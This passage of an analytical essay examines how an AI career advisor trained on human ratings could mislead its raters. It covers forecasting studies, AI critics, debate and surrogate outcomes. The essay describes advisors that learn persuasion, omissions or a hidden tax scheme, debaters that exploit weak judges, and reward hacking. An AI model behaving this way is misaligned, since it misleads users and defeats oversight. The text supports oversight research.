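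Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, worked out why some groups did better. Their model gives every event a hidden score, and the event happens if the score is above zero. Each forecaster has an imperfect reading of that score. Information is how much the reading varies together with the true score, with 1 meaning omniscience, and noise is the rest of the reading's variance. If we treat the hidden score as the outcome, r is roughly

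information / √(information + noise)

The table applies this to forecasts made 30 days before the answer was known. The starting figures differ because each comparison used its own set of questions.

| Comparison | Information | Noise | Approximate r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals without and with training | 0.34 → 0.34 | 0.91 → 0.70 | 0.30 → 0.33 |
| Trained forecasters alone and in teams | 0.31 → 0.45 | 0.77 → 0.54 | 0.30 → 0.45 |
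| Untrained individuals and superforecasters | 0.32 → 0.60 | 1.02 → 0.28 | 0.28 → 0.64 |

The training took about an hour, and trained forecasters were more accurate in all four years. It taught people to avoid well-known biases, but according to the model it worked almost entirely by making their forecasts less erratic. Teamwork helped more, and it was the only remedy that clearly reduced bias. The superforecasters' lead came from selection, training and teamwork together, so it overstates the effect of selection alone.

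These results don't show whether any of the remedies removes systematic rater error. In the model, bias means a general tendency to expect too much or too little change, which shifts all forecasts in the same direction and doesn't affect r. Noise is any variation unrelated to the outcome, so it would include a shared error such as every forecaster overrating events that make a good story. Also, nobody wrote the tournament's questions to win the forecasters' approval, whereas an advisor's plans are optimized for its raters' approval.

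The part of the training on comparison classes, which are sets of similar past cases, looks useful against omissions. Forecasters could tag their explanations with the principles they had used, and Kokotajlo reports that only the use of comparison classes was significantly associated with accuracy. A rater who asks how new accounting practices usually fare will look up the failure rate even if the advisor left it out.

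Prizes for accuracy have drawbacks as well as benefits. About ten days before questions closed, superforecasters began to underestimate the chance of change. Satopää and colleagues suspect that some cared more about finishing first than about being accurate. Someone who believes an event has a 5% chance and enters 0.5% will usually score slightly better, but occasionally much worse. A company that pays bonuses to its top raters could encourage the same exaggeration.

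### Whether the skill carries over to long horizons

The Good Judgment Project's questions mostly concerned events between a month and a year away, so forecasters soon got scores to learn from. A company can't use such scores to find the best raters of ten-year plans until ten years have passed. Weighting raters by their record has the same problem, because such methods need data on past performance (*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, 2021).

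Credentials are a poor guide to forecasting skill. Social scientists who forecast societal trends did no better on average than members of the public, and UCLA Anderson Review's *Experts Struggle to Accurately Forecast Societal Change* notes that about 80% of them had never made forecasts before. In the first tournament, they clearly beat all three simple statistical methods on only one of 12 topics. In a second tournament, which began six months later with 120 teams and newer data, they clearly beat all three on five. However, *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* reports that only one of the first tournament's winning teams won again. Skill may have been less stable among these teams than in the Good Judgment Project, or a single trend may be too little evidence to separate skill from luck.

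Accuracy was higher among people with stronger publication records on a topic, but not among those with more confidence in their own expertise. If the same is true of career advice, a company should choose raters who have studied how new practices turn out over raters who feel sure they know.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a longer-range tournament, asking 169 superforecasters and subject experts about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change, with questions running to 2100. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both groups did far better than educated members of the public. But individuals did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. These rules had an advantage because many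 questions were about unlikely events or slow trends.

The most striking failure was in the forecasts about AI. An AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. For that and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given what happened an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%. All four outcomes depended on the speed of AI progress, so the errors are closer to one mistake than to four. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over the whole set of questions, but it can't correct a mistake that most forecasters make.

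The institute also compared people's accuracy on the short-range questions with their views of the long-range risks, and all the correlations were close to zero. Choosing the best short-range forecasters therefore wouldn't settle which long-range view to trust. Short-range skill could still be useful over long horizons, but nobody knows yet who is right about 2100.

Rating a plan also differs from the tasks in these tournaments. The rater has to judge what would happen if the accountant followed the plan, and perhaps compare that with what would happen if she didn't. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists such conditional forecasts as an open problem even for AI forecasters, which now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions.

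### More time, discussion and second looks

The simplest way to lengthen deliberation is to give one rater more time, but there is little evidence that this improves ratings. In the Good Judgment Project, people who spent longer on their forecasts were more accurate, but they chose how long to spend, so the accurate ones may have been more interested. Nobody seems to have randomly assigned raters of long-range advice to take either an hour or a week.

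Extra time should help when there is something to check. A rater with a free afternoon could find out what similar practices charge and how long they take to become profitable, which would raise w. In the model of quality and persuasion, raising w from 0.3 to 0.8 changes the optimized advisor's outcome from a loss of 0.19B to a gain of 0.23B, which averaging ratings can't do. A rater who spends the afternoon rereading the plan gains much less, because the claims are the same on every reading.

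Experiments on group discussion support the idea that method matters more than time. In *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2026) asked 500 people to estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, first individually and then in chatroom groups of four. The groups' agreed answers had an average error of 0.72 on a standardized scale, compared with 1.18 for the average of the members' first guesses.

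Groups did best when they broke the problem into parts, for example by guessing a building's number of floors and the height of each. Groups that talked longer were not significantly more accurate. In a second experiment with 240 people, groups told to break the problem down were more accurate than groups told to combine their first guesses. In a third, breaking the problem down helped groups more than it helped individuals.

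These questions had answers that anyone could look up, so luck played no role, but the method could still work for career plans. A panel could estimate how many clients would follow the accountant, how much each would pay, and how many months her $60,000 would last. It could then compare these estimates with the plan and more easily notice any missing numbers. This looks like the human remedy most likely to reduce systematic error, although nobody has tested it against an advisor trained to win approval.

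*Deliberation in Guesstimation* reviews studies in which discussion improved a group's answers only if the better-informed members were also more confident and contributed more to those answers. If the most confident rater in a group knows the least, discussion could make the group's rating worse.

A panel should still average its members' ratings after they have talked. Ferreiro, Deroy and Bahrami (2023), in *Compromising improves forecasting*, reanalyzed 88 Good Judgment teams whose members discussed the questions and then entered their own forecasts. Throughout roughly the last 100 days before the deadline, the team average had a smaller error than the typical member. Arithmetic guarantees some of this improvement. If two people give an event chances of 60% and 90% and it happens, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085, but the squared error of their average forecast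 is only 0.0625. The data also show that members still disagreed enough after discussion for averaging to help.

Asking the same rater again later gives a smaller gain, because people tend to repeat their own mistakes. If a rater's two scores for a plan correlate at 0.8, averaging them raises r only from 0.2 to 0.21. In an experiment described in *Deliberation in Guesstimation*, telling people to break the problem down improved their second estimates and worked better than telling them to assume their first answer was wrong. A second look is therefore more useful if the rater approaches the plan in a new way or has learned something since.

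### When debate doesn't bring people together

The 2022 tournament also tested whether long discussion brings informed people closer to agreement on questions about the distant future. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster at 1%. Participants could earn money by persuading others, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group had moved the other much after four months of discussion.

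In comments on the announcement, some participants blamed the format. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies to written arguments, by which time the details were forgotten, and another had wanted to set up calls.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller, more intensive version that the institute tried next. The institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics for eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls. The typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100.

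| Group | Median estimate before | Median estimate after |
|---|---|---|
| Worried about AI | 25% | 20% |
| Skeptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Some of even this small movement didn't come from the debate. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates cited growing attention to AI risk among policymakers and the public. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap. The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds, but they expected one of the best to close only about 5% of the gap.

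The final medians differ by a factor of more than 160, so the members of at least one group probably share a large error that weeks of careful work didn't remove. A company that recruited all its raters from such a group would train that error into its advisor, and the raters' agreement would make their ratings look reliable. Recruiting from both groups would at least reveal the disagreement.

Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when results are unlikely to embarrass them. The participants most concerned about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. Raters of ten-year plans face even less risk of embarrassment.

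The comparison with career advice is limited because the institute chose people who disagreed strongly, and most had thought about AI risk for years, while a rater reading the accountant's plan has no position to defend. People also seem to change their minds more when they have new results to discuss. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scientists who had worked on research with their intellectual opponents. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and most of the others said it was complicated.

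### The ceiling set by unpredictability

Luck limits r even when the raters are perfect. Let P be the share of the variance in outcomes that someone could predict today using everything there is to know today. A rating made today can't correlate with the rest, so

r = a × √P

where a is the correlation between the ratings and the best possible forecast. Since a can't exceed 1, r can't exceed √P. If only 9% of the variance is predictable in advance, the highest possible r is 0.3, however many raters the company hires and however long they think.

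If the ceiling is 0.3 and the raters' r is 0.2, then a is 0.67 and 56% of the variance in their ratings is error. Perfect ratings would raise r by only 0.1, and would raise the expected outcome of the best-rated of 1,000 plans from 0.65 to 0.97. But they would also remove every error that training could exploit. Near the ceiling, a small rise in r can therefore make an advisor much safer to train, even though each client's outcome still depends mostly on luck.

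The ratings set a lower limit on P, the share of variance in outcomes that can be predicted in advance. An average over an unlimited number of raters is still a forecast made in advance, so its correlation with outcomes, r/√ρ, can't exceed √P. With the earlier figures of 0.2 for r and 0.3 for ρ, P must be at least 13%. If P were 9%, raters with an r of 0.2 would have to agree more closely, with ρ at 0.44 or higher, and the correlation between their average rating and outcomes couldn't exceed 0.3.

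Nobody has measured P for career plans. On political questions, superforecasters come closest to showing what is possible. With their information level of 0.60 and no noise, they would have had an r of about 0.77, so the ceiling for those questions was at least that high a month ahead. Kokotajlo writes that political events seem somewhat predictable up to two years out and much harder to predict at five, ten or twenty. Predictability also depends on the topic. Tetlock's specialists did well at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons over a 25-year period.

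A company can raise *a* by finding out more, for instance by asking the accountant how many clients have promised to follow her. It can raise *P* only by choosing a more predictable outcome, such as whether her practice survives its first two years. The advisor would then learn to write plans that help a practice survive two years, which may not be the plans that leave her best off after ten.

### More time with the advisor

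Longer deliberation can make outcomes worse if the rater spends the time talking to the advisor. Suppose an extra hour doubles w from 0.3 to 0.6 because the rater learns more about the plan's merits. If m stays at 1 and h at 0.5, the optimized advisor's outcome improves from −0.19B to +0.09B. If the conversation also doubles m, the outcome returns to −0.19B, and if it triples m, the outcome falls to −0.29B. Extra time helps only if it increases the rater's sensitivity to quality by a larger factor than her sensitivity to persuasion.

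No experiment has measured both effects in people who rate advice, but conversations with AI can change even firmly held beliefs. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier work in which a personalized conversation with a chatbot substantially and durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. The chatbot in that work argued for the truth, and people may be easier to persuade when the evidence supports the AI's position. But a rater who knows little about accounting practices is less able to resist persuasion than someone who believes a conspiracy theory, and can't easily tell which position the evidence supports.

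Group discussion could spread the advisor's effect on raters, since a rater who never spoke to the advisor may hear its arguments from a colleague. And if the advisor makes one poorly informed rater very confident, the group can no longer treat confidence as a sign of knowledge, which it needs to do well.

Raters can get most of the benefit of extra time without this risk by spending it away from the advisor, reading tax rules and survival figures for small firms and talking to people who have opened their own practices. They could also write down their estimate of the accountant's chances before they read the plan. If their estimate doubles after they read it, they can ask which fact in the plan justifies the change.

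## AI assistance for raters

A rater can get help judging the accountant's plan from an AI other than the advisor. One model could point out the plan's flaws, two models could debate it, or a forecasting model could estimate how the accountant would fare if she followed it. Each kind of help is useful if it makes ratings respond more to quality or less to persuasion. In the model of quality and persuasion, halving m helps as much as doubling w.

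### A critic that looks for flaws

A critic reads the accountant's request and the advisor's plan, then lists specific problems with reasons. It might object that her employment contract could bar her from taking clients with her, or that the plan omits how often new practices fail. The rater checks these objections before scoring the plan. Critics should help most with omissions, which raters often miss on their own. Once raters mark plans down for leaving out the failure rate, training stops rewarding the omission.

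A critic can also make strong selection safer. Suppose it catches the tax scheme in 90% of the plans that contain it, and raters reject those plans. Only one plan in 10,000 then contains an undetected scheme, so the best-rated of 1,000 plans has an expected gain of about 0.49, compared with −0.36 without the critic. But if the developer draws 10,000 plans, the chance of picking the scheme returns to 63%, so catching 90% of cases allows only about ten times as much selection. With reinforcement learning, the advisor could learn to describe the scheme in a way the critic misses.

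A 2022 OpenAI study by Saunders and colleagues found that model-written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. Those people could check each summary against the original text, but people rating a career plan can't see how it will turn out over the next ten years.

Researchers can test critics without waiting for outcomes if they plant flaws in the work being reviewed. *Tampered ML* (2026) takes experiment designs from published papers, inserts a realistic flaw, and tests whether leading AI models detect it. Human reviewers see both versions, pick the sounder one, and then judge whether the planted flaw is real and serious. A company could do the same with career plans by changing a tax rule or deleting the failure rate. This method only tests for the kinds of flaws that people know how to plant.

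If all raters read the same critique, their errors may become more alike. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a very small trial in which four people rated a research paper from one AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The four may have agreed more closely because the critique identified real faults or because it steered them to the same opinion. One participant who had consulted the paper itself worried that the critique could be biased.

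When a company averages ratings, a shared critique can make the average less accurate by making raters' scores more correlated with each other. If the critique raises that correlation from 0.3 to 0.7, the correlation between each rater's scores and outcomes (r) would have to rise from 0.2 to 0.28 to keep the average of ten raters as accurate as before. Giving each rater a critique from a different model should make their scores less correlated.

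### Two models that debate the plan

A critic can be wrong or misleading, and debate gives the other side a chance to answer. One model might argue that the accountant should resign now and another that she should stay for two years. Each writes an argument, then reads its opponent's and replies. This usually goes on for about three rounds before the rater picks a winner. Developers can use the verdict as a training reward. They hope that false claims are harder to defend than to expose, so that honest arguments usually win.

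Early results on debate depended on what the judge could see, according to the literature review in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate between stronger models helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. The same year, Kenton and colleagues found that when no text was hidden from the judge, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

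*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka et al., 2025) tested debate on 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. Participants judged factual claims about the disease before and after questioning either two AI debaters or a single AI adviser. GPT-4o played the debaters and the adviser, with access to scientific sources. The single adviser argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

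Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 to argue about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. They ran five experiments with 507 people in total and arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the topic.

| Study | Help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
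| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

In both studies, debate improved people's answers and a single adviser didn't. In the second study, guessing would have been right half the time, which makes the improvement less impressive. The percentages imply that 92 people judged those debates individually, which gives a 95% interval of about 48% to 68% for their final accuracy. The difference between their final accuracy and that of people with a single adviser could also easily be due to chance.

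The COVID-19 results show more clearly what training would reward. People ended up agreeing with the single adviser in 84% of the sessions where it was right and 63% of those where it was wrong, a gap of only 21 percentage points. In debates, the correct side won 70% of the time and the wrong side 30%, a gap of 40 points. Rahman and colleagues report the same difference as a correlation between final judgments and the truth, which was 0.20 with a single adviser and 0.41 with debate.

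That comparison favors debate in one respect, because a real advisor may be right much more than half the time. If people had responded in the same way to a single advisor that was right more than about 70% of the time, they would have ended up with more accurate beliefs than they did after debate. But they would still have rated its wrong answers highly, which is what matters for training.

Debate worked less reliably when AI models were the judges. Carro and colleagues found that it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. Results for the other models were mixed. A developer who replaces human raters with a cheap AI judge therefore can't assume that debate will make the judge more accurate.

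### What debate can settle about the future

These experiments used questions with known answers, so one side was defending something false and the other could look for evidence against it. The accountant's debaters can settle some matters the same way, such as what her contract allows and how many clients have promised to follow her, but not whether those clients will still be with her in 2036. If one debater predicts that 70% will stay and the other 30%, neither is lying, and the rater may choose the forecast that sounds better.

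Debate could still help by separating facts from guesses. A rater who learns that the whole case for resigning depends on one client's promise knows more about the plan's quality. The remaining disagreement might also make the rater less sure of the plan. People in the COVID-19 experiment were overconfident after both kinds of help, but less so after debate.

However, the debaters may share an error. If neither knows that the tax authority will reject the scheme, neither will raise the problem. Carro and colleagues also found that discussion can spread errors among AI judges. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8%.

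Human judges may also defer to a debater that seems to know more than they do, a risk that *Confirmation bias* (2025) discusses. The debaters in both human studies had not been trained against their judges. Carro and colleagues cite experiments in which debate training reduced reward hacking. They also cite others in which debaters trained against a weaker AI judge became more accurate at mathematics but learned to exploit the judge. Nobody seems to have trained debaters on long-range advice and then checked how the advice turned out.

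### How accurate AI forecasts are now

A forecasting model could estimate what debate leaves open. The rater or the company's software turns the plan into questions, such as whether the practice will survive two years and what the accountant will earn in 2036. The model looks up comparable cases and recent news, then gives probabilities for each outcome if she follows the plan and if she doesn't. The rater can use these probabilities when scoring the plan, or the developer can use them as the rating.

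Such models have improved very quickly on short-range questions about the world. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions about economic data, conflicts and other events. In the spring of 2026, superforecasters still led by 0.017 Brier points, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected parity for that November. By July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

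The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which ten professional forecasters answer the same questions as AI bots. A team of the top bots scored 20.03 points per question below the professionals in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 below them in the spring of 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the latest gap is 0.26 points, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

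The ForecastBench result warrants caution. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to extrapolate to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, points out in *Not So Fast* that an earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prediction-market prices available to it. If today's systems also rely heavily on market prices, they may do worse on questions that have no market, such as those about the accountant's practice.

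These results also cover only weeks or months, so they don't establish parity over ten years. ForecastBench ranks a system on its main leaderboard 50 days after submission, and Metaculus says its spring questions all had answers by May.

### Longer horizons and "what if" questions

More capable models can be worse at some long-range forecasts. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked about 30 models to predict quantities that grow faster and faster but may suddenly stop growing. In a strategy game, the correlation between general capability and forecast quality fell from 0.67 at the shortest horizon to −0.42 at the longest. For forecasts of measles cases, it fell from 0.64 at two weeks to −0.41 at 20 weeks.

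The stronger models detected the growth and extended it further, so the top of their predicted range was far too high when growth stopped. With steady growth, stronger models forecast better even when a crash followed. If the accountant's practice goes from 5 clients to 10 to 20, a model that extends the pattern would predict 160 by the sixth year, although she would have run out of hours for new clients long before then.

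Merrill and colleagues also show that the usual yes-or-no scoring can hide this problem. In the game, stronger models did better on yes-or-no questions, with a correlation of 0.45, while their predicted ranges got worse. Telling models what the numbers represented sometimes helped. Given the country and start date, stronger models forecast COVID-19 cases better than weaker ones, but similar information didn't help with hyperinflation. A career adviser's forecasting model should therefore predict a range of incomes, and the developer should test the whole range, not only whether the model can predict if the practice will survive.

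According to Alexander, a Forecasting Research Institute test in about 2025 found that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions, which advice depends on, than on ordinary ones. Experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 expected gradual improvement but thought the models were still behind top superforecasters.

Even a correct conditional forecast may not answer the accountant's question. People who open a practice may earn more because those with many loyal clients are more likely to open one. The forecast would then be high for people who resign, even if resigning did not cause the higher earnings. Researchers at the institute are studying this problem in *Freeciv*, the kind of strategy game Merrill and colleagues used, because they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens, which they cannot do with a person's career.

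### People working with AI forecasts

An accurate forecast helps only if the rater uses it well. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), 991 people answered six forecasting questions and could consult an AI assistant. Some had one of two advanced assistants, one of which the researchers had designed to be overconfident and to neglect how often similar events happen. The control group had a weaker model that gave no numerical predictions. Access to either advanced assistant improved accuracy by 24–28% over the control group. With one unusual question excluded, the improvement was 41% with the good assistant and 29% with the flawed one.

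That is encouraging, but nobody had trained the flawed assistant to win its users' approval. Its errors may also have been easy to notice or different from the users' own.

A smaller pilot suggests that how people use an assistant matters a great deal. Ming (2026) had small teams forecast real events from a betting market, with or without AI (*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*). The scores below are Brier scores multiplied by 100, so lower is better and always answering 50% scores 25.

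| Forecasters | People | Score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI models alone, on average | — | 5.5 |

People who used the AI to check an earlier guess did worse than people without AI. The same could happen to raters who form a view of a plan and then ask an assistant to confirm it. But the groups were tiny, and Ming sorted people into them afterwards by how they had worked. The nine best forecasters were also more curious and more open to being wrong, so their method may not have caused their success. A rater can still write down an estimate before reading the plan, provided the assistant's task is to challenge that estimate.

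Human input may improve AI forecasts more at longer horizons. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a large retail field experiment where AI alone forecast demand best over short, uncertain periods, while human input improved forecasts over long, stable ones. The same review describes a bakery where AI support improved sales forecasts and reduced waste but lowered sales. A better forecast can lead to a worse outcome if people optimize for the wrong quantity.

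### A model that predicted better than experts

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) contains the most direct comparison between human judges and a model trained on outcomes. The researchers collected pairs of research ideas from conference papers, such as two ways to get around a chatbot's safety rules, and asked which had performed better in experiments. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool that searched earlier papers. To keep the model from recalling the answers, they included in every test pair at least one idea published after its training data ended.

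Twenty-five experts judged 45 of the pairs, with five experts per pair. Their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, no better than guessing, while the trained system was right 64.4% of the time. Choosing the best expert on each topic after seeing the answers would have given 60.0%. The system got seven more pairs right than the majority vote did, so the size of its lead is uncertain.

On the full set of 1,585 pairs, the system was right 77% of the time. If predictions and outcomes followed bell curves, that would correspond to an r of about 0.75, and an accuracy of 64.4% would correspond to about 0.44. Without training on outcomes, GPT-4.1 and other leading models of the time were close to chance, even with the search tool.

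Wen and colleagues also tested the system on 33 pairs, each comparing an existing method with an unpublished idea that researchers had carried out for Si and colleagues. The system was right about 21 of them (63.6%, with a 95% interval of about 47% to 80%). This suggests it may work where reviewers' early scores had failed, but the sample is too small to be sure.

Training GPT-4.1 to give only a verdict raised its accuracy to 77%, but training it on its own written reasoning left it at 48%. A rater who consults the more accurate system gets a verdict that is probably correct, but no argument to check. The lack of an argument makes the system less able to persuade the rater, but also leaves the rater unable to tell when the verdict is wrong.

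Wen and colleagues suggest using the system as a reward model for AI-generated ideas. They checked whether it relied on superficial features and found that adding the names of famous laboratories to losing ideas didn't make it favor them. However, it somewhat overrated complex and specialized ideas. An idea generator optimized against it could learn to produce more of those, and the system's accuracy on ideas that people wrote doesn't show how large this effect would be.

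### Errors that the assistant shares with the rater

The easiest way to build a critic or an AI judge is to train it on the same kind of ratings used to train the advisor. The critic would then learn which objections raters find convincing, and the judge would learn which plans they like. If raters overlook the tax scheme, they won't reward the critic for mentioning it. If they like confident prose, the judge will score it highly too, and adding its score to the rater's would help no more than adding another rater with the same taste.

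Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, work out when a person can safely use an AI's forecast without knowing exactly how good it is. In their basic model, with normally distributed errors, the condition amounts to

r_A > r × c

Here r_A is the lowest plausible correlation between the assistant's forecasts and outcomes, r is the correlation between the rater's forecasts and outcomes, and c is the correlation between the two sets of forecasts. The right side is the correlation the assistant's forecasts would have with outcomes if they were only imperfect copies of the rater's.

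When r is 0.2, the assistant's correlation, r_A, must exceed 0.18 if c is 0.9, but only 0.06 if c is 0.3. Combining the rater with an equally good assistant raises the correlation from 0.2 to 0.21 when c is 0.9, and to 0.25 when c is 0.3. A company can measure c in an afternoon by comparing scores on a few hundred plans, but measuring r_A takes ten years.

In data from forecasting and social science, Byun and Wilder found that people's errors and language models' errors were positively correlated. Telling the models to focus on factors others might have missed reduced the correlation but didn't consistently remove it. They propose training models to provide information that people lack.

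An assistant can be trained on forecasts whose outcomes are known, so that it is scored against those outcomes instead of raters' judgments. If it predicts that a practice will survive and the practice closes, it gets no credit for sounding confident. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train models this way on forecasts of world events. But the method needs many questions with known outcomes, and most of those have short time horizons.

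Skill gained by training on short horizons may not transfer to longer ones. In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter model trained this way was ahead of another model, GLM-5.3, at short horizons (56.4 to 48.9) but behind it at long ones (52.3 to 57.4). The two models differ in more than this training, so the result is only suggestive.

Developers can't easily avoid the delay by using past plans. A current model asked in 2026 to judge a plan from 2016 has been trained on text about the pandemic and what happened to interest rates. A fair test would need a model trained on nothing written after 2016, along with records of what people planned and how they fared. Short-range milestones, such as how many clients the accountant has after six months, are easier to train on, but how well they predict her tenth year is also unmeasured.

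### Whether checking is easier than advising

The argument for AI assistance assumes that checking advice is easier than giving it. A critic needs to find only one serious fault in a plan that the advisor has to get right in every respect. A rater who couldn't have worked out the tax rules may still be able to read the paragraph a critic points to. Repeating checks can also make them more reliable. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) bases its guarantees on how often a check passes a false claim and how often a person carries out the check incorrectly. If these rates are at most 20% and 10%, one check misses a false claim at most 30% of the time, and three independent checks all miss it at most 2.7% of the time.

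This argument works for claims that are already true or false. For claims about 2036, nobody knows how often a check accepts a false one, and repeating the check may repeat the same mistake. Judging whether the accountant's practice will succeed requires much the same knowledge of clients, competitors and future software as writing a good plan for it, so checking is no easier than advising. A model that can't forecast the next decade can't do either well.

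Checking may also become less reliable as advisors get stronger. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study by Engels and colleagues of four games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one. For a given gap in ability, debate succeeded most often, but every method's success rate fell as the stronger system improved.

Checking long-range plans is therefore better for ruling out bad ones than for ranking the rest. A critic can reject a plan that relies on an illegal tax scheme or spends the $60,000 twice. But it may find no valid objection either to a plan in which the accountant leaves after two years or to one in which she leaves after four. Choosing between them requires a forecast, and no current evidence shows that an AI can make that forecast better than a rater can.

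## Waiting for outcomes or simulating them

If neither raters nor their assistants can foresee the accountant's tenth year, a developer could stop relying on ratings that require foresight. It could instead wait for the real outcome, measure something earlier that predicts it, or show the rater a simulation of the accountant's situation in 2036.

### How many ten-year results a developer could collect

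Commercial models are retired too soon to be trained on the ten-year results of their advice. Anthropic will retire Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, in January 2027, according to its *Model deprecations* page. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5.1, released the same month, in April 2027. Suppose a career advisor lasts 15 months and writes 10,000 plans a month. When it retires, the developer can have one-year results for the 30,000 plans from its first three months, but no ten-year results for any of its 150,000 plans. The first ten-year results would arrive almost nine years later.

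The developer could use the late results to train a new model, but by 2036 that model would be about eight generations newer than the one that wrote the plans. The plans would also have been written for the tax rules and job market of 2026. The new advisor could still learn lasting facts from the results, such as how often new practices close, but little about the kinds of plan that only it would write.

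Luck also makes each result less informative. If the choice of plan accounts for 4% of the variance in people's outcomes, the average outcome of 100 people who follow the same plan correlates with the plan's true value at 0.9, compared with 0.2 for one person's outcome. But hardly anyone else has the accountant's savings, contract and clients, so a developer would have to average over broad kinds of plan, such as leaving at once or waiting two years, and would learn little about what suits her.

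Even a good average doesn't show what would have happened without the advice. Finding that out takes a randomized trial. In one such trial in the late 1980s, researchers in Riverside, California, randomly assigned 5,445 welfare recipients to a job-training program called GAIN or to a control group. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) reports that the program raised average employment over nine years by 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2. If the effects of two career advisors differed by a quarter of that increase, a trial of the same size would probably miss the difference.

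### Early results as a substitute

Athey and colleagues used the GAIN records to test a way to avoid the nine-year wait. Their surrogate index combines several early measurements, called surrogates, into one prediction of the late outcome. These surrogates include employment and earnings in the first months.

The method needs two sets of data. For career advice, one would come from a current experiment in which the developer randomly assigns people to an old or a new advisor and records how many clients and how much savings they have after a year. The other would be older records of people's first and tenth years, which the developer uses to give each first-year figure a weight based on how strongly it predicts later income. In the simplest version, the developer multiplies the new advisor's effect on each first-year figure by that figure's weight and adds up the results.

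Suppose each extra client after one year predicts $400 more yearly income in year ten, and each extra $1,000 of savings predicts $50 more. If people who use the new advisor average five more clients but $10,000 less in savings, the advisor's estimated effect on yearly income in year ten is 5 × $400 − 10 × $50, or a gain of $1,500.

The estimate is correct on average under three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness:** apart from differences that the developer has recorded and adjusted for, only chance determines who gets which advisor. Random assignment ensures this.
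- **Surrogacy:** the advisor affects the late outcome only through the surrogates. If we already know a person's first-year figures and background, learning which advisor she used tells us nothing more about her later income.
- **Comparability:** the first-year figures predict later income in the same way in the old records and in the current experiment.

To test the method, Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's long-run results and estimated the index's weights from data on 13,725 people in three other parts of California. The next table compares the index with simply assuming that the program's average effect so far will continue. The real nine-year effect was 6.4 points.

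| Quarters of data | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

The program's early gains faded, so extrapolating from the first six quarters would have given almost twice the real effect. The index's estimate was close to the real effect because it used the relation between early and later employment in the other places. With a single quarter of data, however, its estimate was only a sixth of the real effect.

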